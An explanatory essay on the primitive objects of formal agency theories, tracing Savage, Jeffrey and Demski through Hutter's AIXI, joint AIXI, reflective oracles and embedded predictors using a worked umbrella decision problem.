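# What formal theories of agency in AI alignment take as given: histories, random variables, partitions and frames

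## What does it mean for a theory of agents to start from one object and not another?

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue the aims their makers intend. Researchers in one part of it, agent foundations, try to define in exact mathematical terms what an agent is, so that they can prove things about agents nobody has built yet. Loosely, an agent is anything that chooses its actions based on what it believes and wants, such as a person, a company or a chess program. A formal definition has proved hard to find. In *Agent foundations*, an essay on how the field works, Alex Altair writes that its researchers are "still working out what mathematical objects are the right ones". He sees no use for experiments in settling the question. A commenter disputes this in a long reply, arguing that researchers can test humans and present-day AI models, and that a theory of agency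 should have consequences for both.

Five research programs each start from a different object. Marcus Hutter's universal AI starts from the interaction history, the sequence of actions an agent takes and percepts it receives. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's infra-Bayesianism starts from sets of possible environments, though Kosoy later started instead from facts about computations. Scott Garrabrant has proposed Cartesian frames, which start from a table of an agent's options against its environment's options, and finite factored sets, which start from a finite set and several ways of dividing it into parts. In their work on natural latents, John Wentworth and David Lorell start from random variables, quantities whose values depend on how things turn out, and look for hidden variables that account for the relations among them.

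A primitive object is one that a formal theory takes as given and does not define from anything else. Anything the theory defines or proves with its help is derived. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) takes an agent's free choice from a set of acts as its primitive. A modeler can then work out what the agent is able to bring about, or what happens when two agents pool their options, but not whether the thing has options in the first place, because the modeler assumed that it does by writing down a table of its options. Starting from random variables leaves that question open, but nothing in the starting material looks like an option, so the modeler has to define one.

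### The umbrella problem

A small decision problem makes these differences easier to see. A person going out can take an umbrella or leave it, and it will either rain or stay dry. She values the four possible results as follows.

| | rain | dry |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | 7 | 7 |
| none | 0 | 10 |

A set is a collection of distinct things. The problem has a set of four worlds, where a world is one complete way things could turn out at the chosen level of detail. A function is a rule that assigns to each member of one set exactly one member of another. The table is a function that assigns each world a number, which decision theorists call its utility. An event is a set of worlds. For example, "it rains" is the set that contains (umbrella, rain) and (none, rain). Four worlds yield sixteen events, including the empty set and the set of all four.

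A probability distribution gives each world a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers add up to 1. The probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of its worlds. The probability of A given B is the probability that both hold divided by the probability of B. The expected utility of an option is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by its probability.

In version one, she decides without knowing whether it will rain. Suppose she gives rain a probability of 0.4. Taking the umbrella is worth 7 whatever the weather, and going without it has an expected value of 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6, so she takes it. She would leave it at home if she gave rain a probability below 0.3.

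In the second version, she sees the sky before she chooses. She now has four options, because she can decide separately what to do in each kind of weather.

| | rain | dry | expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| always take it | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| never take it | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| take it if it rains | 7 | 10 | 8.8 |
| take it if it is dry | 0 | 7 | 4.2 |

Seeing the sky is worth 1.8 to her, the difference between 8.8 and 7. The worlds and their utilities are the same as in version one, and only the options have changed. In a theory with only worlds and utilities, the two versions would be identical.

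Two events are independent when the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities. In version one, it is natural to treat her choice and the weather as independent. Now suppose she has a bad knee that aches on half of all days. It rains on 80% of the aching days and never on the others. She never notices the ache, but it makes her more likely to take the umbrella, which she does on three quarters of the aching days and one quarter of the rest. This gives the following joint probabilities.

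| | rain | dry |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| none | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Umbrella and rain are no longer independent, because the probability of both is 0.3, which is more than 0.5 × 0.4. But on aching days the probability of both is 0.6, which is the product of 0.75 and 0.8. Umbrella and rain are conditionally independent given the state of the knee, because once we know whether the knee aches, learning about one gives no further information about the other. Whether the knee aches is a random variable. *Decision Problems* treats each option as a random variable too, one that assigns a utility to every state of the world. Going without an umbrella, for example, is the variable that equals 0 in rain and 10 in dry weather.

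### Savage: an act is a function

Decision theorists disagreed about where numbers like the 0.4 and the 7 come from long before anyone worked on AI alignment, and they took different things as given. *On rereading Savage* (2021) recounts that Bruno de Finetti took the value of money as given and derived a person's probabilities from the bets she would accept, while John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in 1947, took probabilities as given and derived utilities from preferences among lotteries. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, a result has a utility of 7 if she is indifferent between getting it for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of the result worth 10 and a 30% chance of the result worth 0. Because the theory specifies the probabilities in each lottery, nobody can ask within it whether they are her own.

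In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) starts from a set of states, which describe whatever a person is uncertain about, and a set of consequences, which are things that may happen to her. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. For example, "go without the umbrella" assigns getting soaked to rain, and walking with nothing to carry to dry weather. The person prefers some acts to others, and Savage derives both her probabilities and her utilities from those preferences alone.

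Savage derives the agent's probabilities first, then her utilities. She can bet on rain or bet, for the same prize, that a coin she believes fair will land in one of several chosen patterns. Three tosses make eight equally likely patterns. If she prefers betting on rain to betting on three of them, but prefers betting on four of them to betting on rain, her probability for rain lies between 0.375 and 0.5. Ten tosses make 1,024 patterns, and if her probability for rain is 0.4, she will prefer betting on rain to betting on 409 patterns, but prefer betting on 410 patterns to betting on rain. Savage's sixth axiom guarantees events of arbitrarily small probability, so the bounds can be narrowed without limit. Another axiom ensures that the size of the prize does not affect which event she bets on. Once her probabilities are fixed, every act is in effect a lottery, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's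 theorem gives her utilities.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, then exactly one probability function represents her beliefs, and her utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit. This uniqueness holds only among representations that give a consequence the same utility in every state. If utility may vary with the state, one can halve the probability of rain, double every utility in rain, and rescale the probabilities to sum to one. The preferences stay the same, but the probability of rain changes.

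Savage can handle version two of the umbrella problem because he treats the choice of a whole policy as a single decision, so his formalism does not need to represent time. When he analyzes a person who observes an event before choosing between two acts, he gets four acts, which match the four rows above. Taken to its limit, this approach would have a person choose one policy for the rest of her life, which Savage calls "utterly ridiculous". He thought such planning was beyond human power even for a game of chess or a picnic. One therefore has to work with small worlds that leave most things out, and he admitted that he could not formulate criteria for selecting them. Garrabrant and colleagues cite this problem as one motive for Cartesian frames, since the best act in a small world may not be the best when one describes the situation more finely.

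Savage's theory also requires the agent to have preferences among acts that make no sense. Its axioms require that learning the state never changes which of two consequences she prefers. "Carrying an umbrella" and "going without" break that rule, since the first is better in rain and the second in dry weather, so the consequences have to include the weather. That gives four consequences and two states, and Savage requires a preference among all sixteen functions from states to consequences. Only four of these make sense, and the other twelve include acts such as one that yields a walk in dry weather if it rains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this an internal tension, because the consequences must be detailed, but the more detail they include, the more of the acts are nonsense.

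Savage's sure-thing principle tells an agent comparing two acts to ignore the states in which both have the same result. This is reasonable only if her choice has no bearing on which state obtains. The entry's counterexample is a smoker who divides the states by how long she will live, which smoking can affect. One can usually find better states, such as her body's disposition to react to smoke, but choosing them requires already knowing which things she considers independent of her acts, and the theory was meant to work out her beliefs. She also cannot have a probability that she will take an umbrella, because events in Savage's theory are sets of states, and her own act is not among them. Savage also notes that his idealized person cannot be uncertain about any mathematical question that logic can decide, such as a digit of π.

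*Mixed Extensions of Decision Problems under Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2013) takes as primitives actions, states and a function from action-state pairs to consequences. Each action then induces a Savage act. Starting from a list of things the person can do excludes the nonsense functions, such as the one that gives a walk in the dry while it rains, but the modeller then has to supply the list.

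### Jeffrey: an act is a proposition

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey removed the division between acts and states. He uses one kind of object, the proposition, which one can picture as a set of worlds. "It rains" and "she takes the umbrella" are both propositions. Each has a probability and a desirability, which measures how good it would be if the proposition were true. An act is a "proposition which is within the agent's power to make true if he pleases", in the definition Garrabrant and colleagues quote.

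To get the desirability of a proposition, split it into the ways it could come true, and average their desirabilities, weighting each by its probability given the proposition:

Des(p) = Des(p₁) · P(p₁ | p) + Des(p₂) · P(p₂ | p) + …

With the probabilities from the story of the knee, taking the umbrella has desirability 7. Going without has desirability 0 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8 = 8, because it rains on only one in five of the days when she goes without. Rain has desirability 5.25 and dry weather has desirability 9. Savage's theory cannot represent the desirability of the weather or the probability of 0.5 that she takes the umbrella.

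Jeffrey's equation ranks leaving the umbrella first, whereas Savage's, with rain at 0.4 whatever she does, ranked taking it first. Most people will feel that Savage is right about this case, because leaving the umbrella at home doesn't prevent rain and is only evidence that her knee isn't aching. The two equations agree if she notices the ache, because rain then has probability 0.8 whether or not she takes the umbrella, and leaving it is worth 2. The choice of object isn't necessarily to blame for the bad advice. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an online essay comparing Savage with Jeffrey, separates the framework (which things have probabilities and utilities) from the rule (which act to choose given those numbers). One can keep propositions as the only objects and add a rule based on what an act causes, as the philosophers James Joyce and Richard Bradley have done. In Savage's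 framework, she could not describe the dependence between her choice and the rain.

The essay's own argument for Jeffrey's framework is that it meets two requirements that come with treating an agent as part of the physical world. The model should contain every proposition the agent can entertain, including those about herself, and nothing she thinks impossible. Savage's framework meets neither requirement.

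Jeffrey can derive less as a result. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the theorem that corresponds to Savage's. Its distinctive axiom, averaging, requires that when p and q exclude each other, "p or q" is never better than both or worse than both. In the example, "umbrella or none" comes to 7.5, between 7 and 8. A second axiom, impartiality, is harder to justify, and Jeffrey defended it with the remark that it "is there because we need it". Bolker derived probabilities and desirabilities from these axioms, but more than one pair of them fits the same preferences. In the umbrella example, multiplying each world's probability by 0.1u + 0.25, where u is the world's utility, and dividing u by the same factor gives a second pair.

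| world | probability | utility | new probability | new utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| umbrella, rain | 0.3 | 7 | 0.285 | 7.37 |
| umbrella, dry | 0.2 | 7 | 0.19 | 7.37 |
| none, rain | 0.1 | 0 | 0.025 | 0 |
| none, dry | 0.4 | 10 | 0.5 | 8 |

The new probabilities still add up to 1, and every proposition keeps its place in her ranking, but the probability of rain has fallen from 0.4 to 0.31. The order of the probabilities has also changed. "She takes the umbrella" used to be more likely than "she goes without and it stays dry", and now it is less likely. No choice she could make among these propositions would reveal which set of numbers is hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that this may be a main reason why economists have largely ignored Jeffrey, since they have traditionally doubted claims about beliefs that preferences can't establish. Joyce thinks Jeffrey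 is right, and that only axioms as demanding as Savage's could derive a unique probability from preferences.

Version two causes a less familiar difficulty. Over the four worlds, the nearest thing to the policy "take it if it rains" is the proposition that contains (umbrella, rain) and (none, dry). This proposition is true whenever umbrella and weather match, even by luck. If she chooses without knowing the weather, takes the umbrella nine days in ten and has a sound knee, the proposition's desirability is 7.43, while the policy is worth 8.8. Describing the policy requires adding propositions about her plans, or conditionals such as "if it rains, she takes it". Bradley added conditionals to Jeffrey's theory in 1998 and, with a few more axioms, also recovered Savage's uniqueness.

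### Demski: events before worlds

So far a proposition has been a set of worlds, but Bolker's axioms require only a collection of events closed under "and", "or" and "not". They also assume that one can always divide an event further, so no event in the collection describes a world completely. Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, builds on this in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), which argues against a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, beliefs are about complete physical configurations of the universe, utility is a function of those configurations, and a computer program could calculate that function to any accuracy.

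In his example, pushing a button on any day is worth 10, and never pushing it is worth −10. A world can be written as an endless string of digits, with 0 for each day without a push and 1 for the day of the push. A program that reads the string can output 10 when it reaches a 1. If the string is all zeros, the program reads forever, because no finite number of zeros rules out a later push. Reductive utility therefore excludes this preference, even though it is easy to state.

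A theory can instead start from events. If the agent gives probability 1/4 to a push on the first day, 1/8 to the second, 1/16 to the third and so on, and 1/2 to no push ever, her expected utility begins at 0. After one day without a push, the chance that she will ever push is 1/3 and her expected utility is −3.3. After two days, it is −6. These numbers are easy to calculate, even though no program can evaluate a whole world. She only has to evaluate the events she thinks about and keep those evaluations consistent as she learns.

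In a critical review under the post, the reviewer agrees that the reductive view has a real problem with what preferences are about. People care about human welfare, and an agent whose utility function was defined over quarks would have to rebuild it whenever its theory of physics changed. But the reviewer thinks Jeffrey's framework only hints at a solution, because it doesn't specify the language for stating events. The reviewer adds that the version of infra-Bayesianism built on computations addresses the same problem and keeps a utility function.

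The reviewer gives a counterexample on computability. Suppose a computer program is picked at random at the beginning of time, and the button is pushed on day n exactly if the program halts after n steps. A computer can calculate the probability of any finite run of days, but the probability that the button is ever pushed is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute. So moving from worlds to events makes the button tractable under some beliefs but not others, which is much less than the example seemed to show. Demski later wrote that he had combined three separate points into one "false dichotomy for illustration": that one can define beliefs directly on events, that one can define utility directly on events, and that uncomputable utilities then look less strange. The counterexample affects only the third point.

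A theory that starts from events can still have worlds. Marshall Stone proved in the 1930s that one can recover worlds from any such collection of events, as the largest consistent selections from it. But if the theory starts from events, as Demski's does, the agent no longer has to be able to evaluate anything as large as a world.

A derivation also shows less than it may seem to about which concept comes first in an actual mind. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Kenny Easwaran describes an orthodoxy, shared by Savage and Jeffrey, that treats preference as the fundamental concept, and he builds an alternative. One commenter under *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* notes that such theorems often go from preference to probability and utility and back to preference. Which concept to call primitive is then partly up to the theorist, and what matters is how useful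 the choice is.

The starting object determines what a theory of agents takes as given, what can be derived from it and whether the answer is unique, and what the theory cannot express. For example, a theory may require someone to specify by hand that taking the umbrella is something the agent does and rain is something that happens to her. It may also be unable to express the difference between deciding without seeing the sky and deciding after seeing it.

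## What is an agent when the theory starts from histories of actions and observations?

Marcus Hutter introduced universal AI in 2000 to describe an ideal agent, AIXI, that could learn to do well in any environment a computer can simulate. In this theory, an agent and its environment take turns, with the agent producing an action and the environment returning a percept. The interaction history is written a₁e₁a₂e₂ and so on, where aₜ is the action at step t and eₜ is the percept that follows it. Universal AI includes time, which Savage left out by treating a whole plan as a single act. Its environments, policies and beliefs are all functions on interaction histories.

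### Turns, environments and policies

The theory starts from two finite sets, called alphabets, one of actions and one of percepts. A percept consists of an observation and a reward, a number whose total the agent tries to maximize. In the umbrella problem, the actions are "umbrella" and "none", the observations are "rain" and "dry", and the rewards are 0, 7 and 10, so there are six percepts.

The agent always moves first, so the problem needs two steps for her to see the sky before she chooses. Her first action has no effect. She sees the sky in the first percept, which carries a reward of 0. She then takes the umbrella or leaves it, and the second percept carries the reward given in the table. The sequence none, (dry, 0), none, (dry, 10) is one possible interaction history.

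An environment is a function ν that gives the probability of the percepts up to step t, for any sequence of actions up to step t:

ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

The double bar distinguishes this from an ordinary conditional probability, because the actions after it are inputs and have no probabilities of their own. In the umbrella problem, seeing rain and then getting 7 has probability 0.4 if her second action is "umbrella" and 0 if it is "none". For each of the four sequences of two actions, the probabilities of the percepts add up to 1, so the probabilities of all the two-step interaction histories add up to 4.

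Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, state the condition that an environment must satisfy, whatever the next action is:

Σ over eₜ₊₁ of ν(e₁…eₜ₊₁ ‖ a₁…aₜ₊₁) ≤ ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

A function that meets this condition is called a chronological semimeasure. "Chronological" means that the percepts so far cannot depend on an action the agent has not yet taken, which is why aₜ₊₁ does not appear on the right. "Semimeasure" refers to the ≤ sign, where an ordinary probability measure would have an equals sign.

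A policy gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every interaction history. Once we fix her idle first action, only two interaction histories can come before her real decision, one for each sky, and she has two actions after each. That makes four policies, the same four that filled the rows of the table for version two. To find the value of the best one, work backward from the last step:

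max over a₁ · Σ over e₁ · max over a₂ · Σ over e₂ of (r₁ + r₂) · ν(e₁e₂ ‖ a₁a₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards, and the result is 8.8, as before. In version one she acts before she receives any percept, so the maximum comes before the sum and the value falls to 7. The two versions are therefore different environments.

### Environments that stop

The ≤ sign is there because universal AI identifies environments with computer programs that can toss coins. Some programs run forever without producing the next percept, and no algorithm can separate these from the rest, so the theory has to include them all. When a program might stall, the probabilities of its next percepts add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is called the semimeasure loss.

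One can read the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. A reward at step t is multiplied by 1/2ᵗ. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Always choosing action 2 would be worth 2 if it were safe, but the risk reduces this to 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3.

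We can also read the missing probability as ignorance. The hypothesis then merely stops making predictions, and it stands for a set of probability distributions, each dividing the missing probability differently. Infra-Bayesianism, the subject of the next section, starts from sets like these. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death.

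The choice between the death and ignorance readings starts to matter when the agent's goal is something other than a sum of rewards. AIXI maximizes the rewards contained in its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum of rewards with a utility function that scores whole interaction histories. On the death reading, someone must then decide how good it is for the interaction to stop after each possible history. With rewards, the usual formula counts everything after the end as 0, so an agent whose rewards are all negative will seek to die, a result they report from earlier work. On the ignorance reading, they compute expectations with a Choquet integral, a way of averaging when probabilities do not add up to 1. It gives the standard value when the utility is a sum of discounted rewards, and it is somewhat easier for a computer to approximate than expected utility on the death reading.

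### A mixture of every environment

Suppose the agent faces version one of the umbrella problem every day but no longer knows which environment she is in. She considers two, a wet one where it rains on 80% of days and a dry one where it rains on 20%. She gives the wet one a weight of 1/3 and the dry one 2/3, which makes the probability of rain 0.4, so she takes the umbrella. If it rains, Bayes' rule raises the weight of the wet environment to 2/3 and the probability of rain tomorrow to 0.6. If it stays dry, the weight falls to 1/9 and the probability of rain to 0.27. The umbrella isn't worth taking when that probability is below 0.3, so she leaves it at home the next day.

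AIXI does the same with an infinite list of environments. The list contains every chronological semimeasure that is lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can produce ever higher estimates that approach each probability from below, though it may never know how close it has come. The universal mixture is

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ over i of wᵢ · νᵢ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

Every weight wᵢ is positive, and together they add up to at most 1. A common choice is 2 to the power −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment. An environment whose shortest program has 10 bits gets a weight of 1/1024. At step t, AIXI chooses the action that maximizes

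Σ over eₜ · max over aₜ₊₁ · Σ over eₜ₊₁ · … · max over aₘ · Σ over eₘ of (rₜ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

where m is the last step it cares about. This is the umbrella calculation with more steps and with ξ in place of a known environment.

Because ξ is a sum, it is never smaller than any one of its terms. If the true environment is on the list with a weight of 1/1024, then ξ gives the percepts that occur at least 1/1024 of their true probability, however long the interaction lasts. The base-2 logarithm of 1024 is 10, so ξ's total prediction loss is at most 10 bits more than that of someone who knew the true environment from the start. That limit covers the agent's entire future, so its prediction errors must die away. The limit holds only if the true environment is on the list.

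### What the modeler has to supply

A modeler who uses this theory first chooses the action and percept alphabets, which decides which symbols count as the agent's actions. The modeler also assumes time steps, strictly alternating turns, and a channel that always carries one action out and one percept in. The theory derives none of these. Like a Cartesian frame, which takes the agent's table of options as given, it offers no way to ask whether the thing under study has actions at all.

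The theory also assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite the agent's policy. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's view that mind and body are separate. It reports the usual comparison of AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees only the screen and presses only the buttons.

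Suppose that at step 1 somebody gives the umbrella owner a drug that will make her leave the umbrella behind whatever the weather. The formula still has a maximum over a₂, so she still expects to choose the best action at step 2. An environment can represent the drug as making her action useless, so that "umbrella" gives the same reward as "none", but it cannot represent a change in how she chooses.

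Environments also depend on the agent only through her actions. Suppose a neighbor knows her so well that at step 1 he always correctly announces what she will do at step 2. No environment can include him, because the probability of e₁ cannot depend on a₂.

### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to put the agent inside its world is to let the same rules generate its actions and its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter found that researchers usually assumed this would fail, and that nobody seemed to have analyzed it in detail. They start from the universal distribution that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 for predicting any sequence of symbols. It mixes all lower semicomputable semimeasures on the entire string a₁e₁a₂e₂…, so each hypothesis assigns probabilities to actions as well as percepts. Such a hypothesis can easily include the neighbor who foresees her choice.

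To choose an action, the agent predicts what percept would probably follow if the string continued with each possible action, and then plans as AIXI does. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI. In AIXI, a hypothesis's weight changes only when a percept arrives, but in joint AIXI it also changes when the agent acts, because a hypothesis that made the action likely gains weight.

The umbrella owner with the bad knee is an example. She has two hypotheses, that her knee aches and that it is sound, and gives each a weight of 1/2. She leaves the umbrella at home on one in four aching days and three in four sound days. Conditional on leaving it, the weight of the aching knee drops to 1/4 and the probability of rain to 0.2, so joint AIXI leaves the umbrella at home, the choice given by Jeffrey's equation. AIXI assigns no probabilities to her actions, so it puts rain at 0.4 whether or not she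 takes the umbrella, and it takes the umbrella, the choice given by Savage's equation. Wyeth and Hutter therefore describe joint AIXI as following a form of evidential decision theory, the rule that picks the action you would be most pleased to learn you had taken.

They also describe a halfway version, which first turns each joint hypothesis into an environment by dropping its probabilities for the actions, then mixes the environments. In the knee example, this makes the probability of rain 0.4 whichever action she considers. They prove that this mixture gives any percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture gives them, and likewise for joint AIXI's mixture.

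Joint AIXI's mixture has no such guarantee. Wyeth and Hutter test it on a very simple environment, in which the agent picks 0 or 1 and the reward is a copy of that number. AIXI's mixture includes this environment with a fixed weight, so it always gives the copied rewards at least that much probability. For joint AIXI, they prove that the probability of the copied rewards shrinks to 0 along some infinite sequence of actions, so joint AIXI must give the correct reward a probability below 1 on infinitely many steps. If it gave the correct reward a probability of 0.9 on fifty steps and 1 on all the others, the product of these probabilities would already be about 0.005. The proof uses a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about predicting some of the bits in a sequence when an adversary picks the rest. Wyeth and Hutter find the theorem surprising, since a person would spot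 the pattern at once.

Normalizing the universal distribution fixes this case. This means dividing the probability of each possible next symbol by the total for all of them, so that they add up to 1. The normalized distribution learns to predict any symbols that a program can compute from what came before, even when an adversary chooses all the others. A normalized joint AIXI therefore comes to predict every deterministic environment correctly, as long as it keeps receiving percepts.

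Together, the two results show that on the bad steps joint AIXI still gives substantial probability to there being no next percept, rather than to the wrong reward. After normalization, the probability of the copied reward approaches 1, so the probability of the wrong reward must become negligible by comparison. Only the missing probability can then be keeping the unnormalized probability of the copied reward down.

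In the umbrella problem, repeated daily, the sky and the agent's action determine the reward, so the normalized mixture learns the table of rewards. But the sky is random, and the theorem does not guarantee that the mixture will learn how often it rains. Wyeth and Hutter think the positive result is unlikely to extend to random environments, but the question is open.

In the negative result, an adversary defeats joint AIXI by choosing a sequence of actions that no program can compute. A real joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce such a sequence, so nobody knows whether it would behave well in ordinary environments. Wyeth and Hutter assumed the worst about the actions because they had no useful guarantee about them. Joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so those hypotheses leave out the process that chooses its actions.

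### The grain of truth

This is an instance of a problem that the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer described in 1993 for players in a repeated game. Bayesian predictions converge to the truth if the truth has positive weight among the hypotheses, a condition Kalai and Lehrer called a grain of truth. AIXI meets this condition only when the true environment is lower semicomputable. AIXI's own policy is not lower semicomputable, so its hypotheses don't include an environment that contains a second AIXI.

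Suppose that each morning the umbrella owner believes the story about the knee, works out that going without the umbrella is better, and leaves it at home. She now leaves it every day, whether or not her knee aches, and the story doesn't include that policy. She expects rain on 20% of the days she goes without it, but it rains on 40% of them, and if she has no other hypothesis, she never finds out why.

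Adding the missing policy to the list does not solve the problem. Suppose two players each have a list of policies the other might follow. Player 1's best response to his beliefs may be missing from player 2's list. If player 2 adds it, her beliefs change, and her own best response may change to a policy that is missing from player 1's list. To avoid this, a list must already contain the best responses to beliefs about which of its policies the other player follows.

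Small lists of this kind exist. For example, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the list could consist of policies that cooperate until a set date or until another player defects, and then defect forever. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) explains that the best response to any beliefs about which of these policies the others follow is also on the list. But the players must know the game and consider very few policies. For rich lists, the literature long offered mainly impossibility proofs.

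Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano invented in 2015, offer a way around this problem. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?", where the program may itself consult the oracle. It answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

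Allowing the oracle to answer at random prevents a contradiction. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. The oracle can be consistent only by answering yes or no with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the only case in which the oracle may answer at random.

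A program can find another program's probabilities to any accuracy without running it, by asking the oracle how each probability compares with one half, then with a quarter or three quarters, and so on. Two players can therefore predict each other without each simulating the other simulating him. If a program sometimes stalls, the oracle divides the missing probability among the possible outputs so that the total is always 1. If a program never produces anything, any probabilities that add up to 1 are allowed.

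*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), by Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, proves that if an agent considers every environment that programs with such an oracle can compute, then one of these programs can also compute a best policy for the agent. The agent therefore considers environments that contain other agents as powerful as itself. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, write that the 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply a solution.

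In matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the coins match and the other if they differ, Bayesian players who care mostly about the next round end up choosing nearly at random, as classical game theory recommends, without being told to randomize. The impossibility proofs do not apply, because they assume that for every random policy the list contains a deterministic one that always picks some action the random policy might well have picked. The oracle's list does not satisfy this assumption. It contains a policy that at step t does the opposite of what the t-th program would do, so every deterministic program disagrees with it at some step.

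Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's answers, though the error at any stage is unknown. Exact AIXI is not limit-computable. The reflective version is thus easier to approximate even though it has a wider set of hypotheses, and for this reason Wyeth and Hutter consider it an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. They say its main limitation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what the theory implies about an agent that improves itself.

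Wyeth and colleagues instead question the requirement that all the players consult the same oracle, which seems hard to justify for people. They suggest, more speculatively, that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of one mind.

### Self-AIXI and the agent on the tape

A shared oracle is a more natural assumption for an agent that predicts only itself. Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed such an agent, Self-AIXI, in 2023. It keeps AIXI's mixture over environments and adds a second mixture over the policies it might be running. At each step it chooses the action with the highest expected reward, assuming all its later actions will follow its predictions about itself. Its formula therefore maximizes only over the present action, whereas AIXI's also maximizes over future ones.

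This changes the value of seeing the sky. AIXI values it at 8.8 because it assumes that it will choose correctly afterward. A self-predicting agent that expects to respond correctly to the sky only nine times in ten would value it at 0.4 × 6.3 + 0.6 × 9.7 = 8.34. Self-AIXI could also learn that it always leaves the umbrella after taking the drug, since a policy can depend on earlier percepts.

Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's behavior converges to AIXI's, but they had to assume that Self-AIXI's own policy was among those it considered, and they did not construct a class of policies for which this holds. Wyeth and colleagues construct such a class using reflective oracles. They note that the convergence proof also requires a technical condition that nobody has shown to hold for any choice of policies and environments.

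Self-AIXI still keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Its actions change only the weights of its policies, while its percepts change only the weights of its environments. It therefore can't represent the story about the knee, in which her action tells her something about the weather. Wyeth and Hutter show that the joint mixture's predictions are equivalent to AIXI's up to a constant factor if the agent and environment are assumed to be independent.

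In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed several degrees of embedding. In the most extreme, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Anything that happens to the tape can happen to the agent, so the drug, the neighbor and death need no special treatment. But the model doesn't distinguish actions from other bits. Wyeth and Hutter grant that it seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

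### Universes in place of environments

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) starts, as joint AIXI does, from one distribution over actions and percepts. Each hypothesis, called a universe, gives the probability of the next action as well as the next percept, and the agent uses both to update the weights it gives to universes. To plan, the agent finds the best policy under the weighted mixture's probability for each percept given an action. This requires the mixture to give every interaction history nonzero probability, since otherwise the agent could not evaluate an action it was sure it would never take.

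The main example is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. An agent that assigns its twin a fixed probability p of cooperating expects 3p from cooperating and 4p + 1 from defecting, so it defects whatever p is. An agent that reasons over universes considers only those in which the twins act alike. If it cooperates, only universes in which both cooperate remain, and if it defects, only those in which both defect. It therefore expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

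The same reasoning led the umbrella owner to leave her umbrella at home, which was a mistake. The two cases differ in whether the connection is real. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the true universe has a positive weight (the grain of truth), the agent's predictions converge to the truth along the interaction history that actually happens. Suppose the umbrella owner acts on her calculation every day, so that her knee has no influence on her, and cares only about that day's reward. If she went without the umbrella infinitely often, her prediction of rain on those days would approach 0.4, and the value of going without would approach 6. Taking it is worth 7, so she would have stopped, which means she can leave it at home only a finite number of times. The twin's behavior really does match the agent's, so experience does not undermine cooperation.

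In this theory, the true universe includes the agent's own policy, which depends on the agent's prior weights, so changing the weights changes the true universe. In AIXI's setting, by contrast, the true environment stays the same whatever the agent believes. Meulemans and colleagues therefore need universes that contain agents with the beliefs under discussion. They get these from reflective oracles and from a new construction, a universal predictor that remains consistent when the universes it considers contain agents using that same predictor.

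They also argue that agents that favor short programs will expect similar agents to behave alike. A universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so it starts with more weight. Such agents settle into a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is best given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others.

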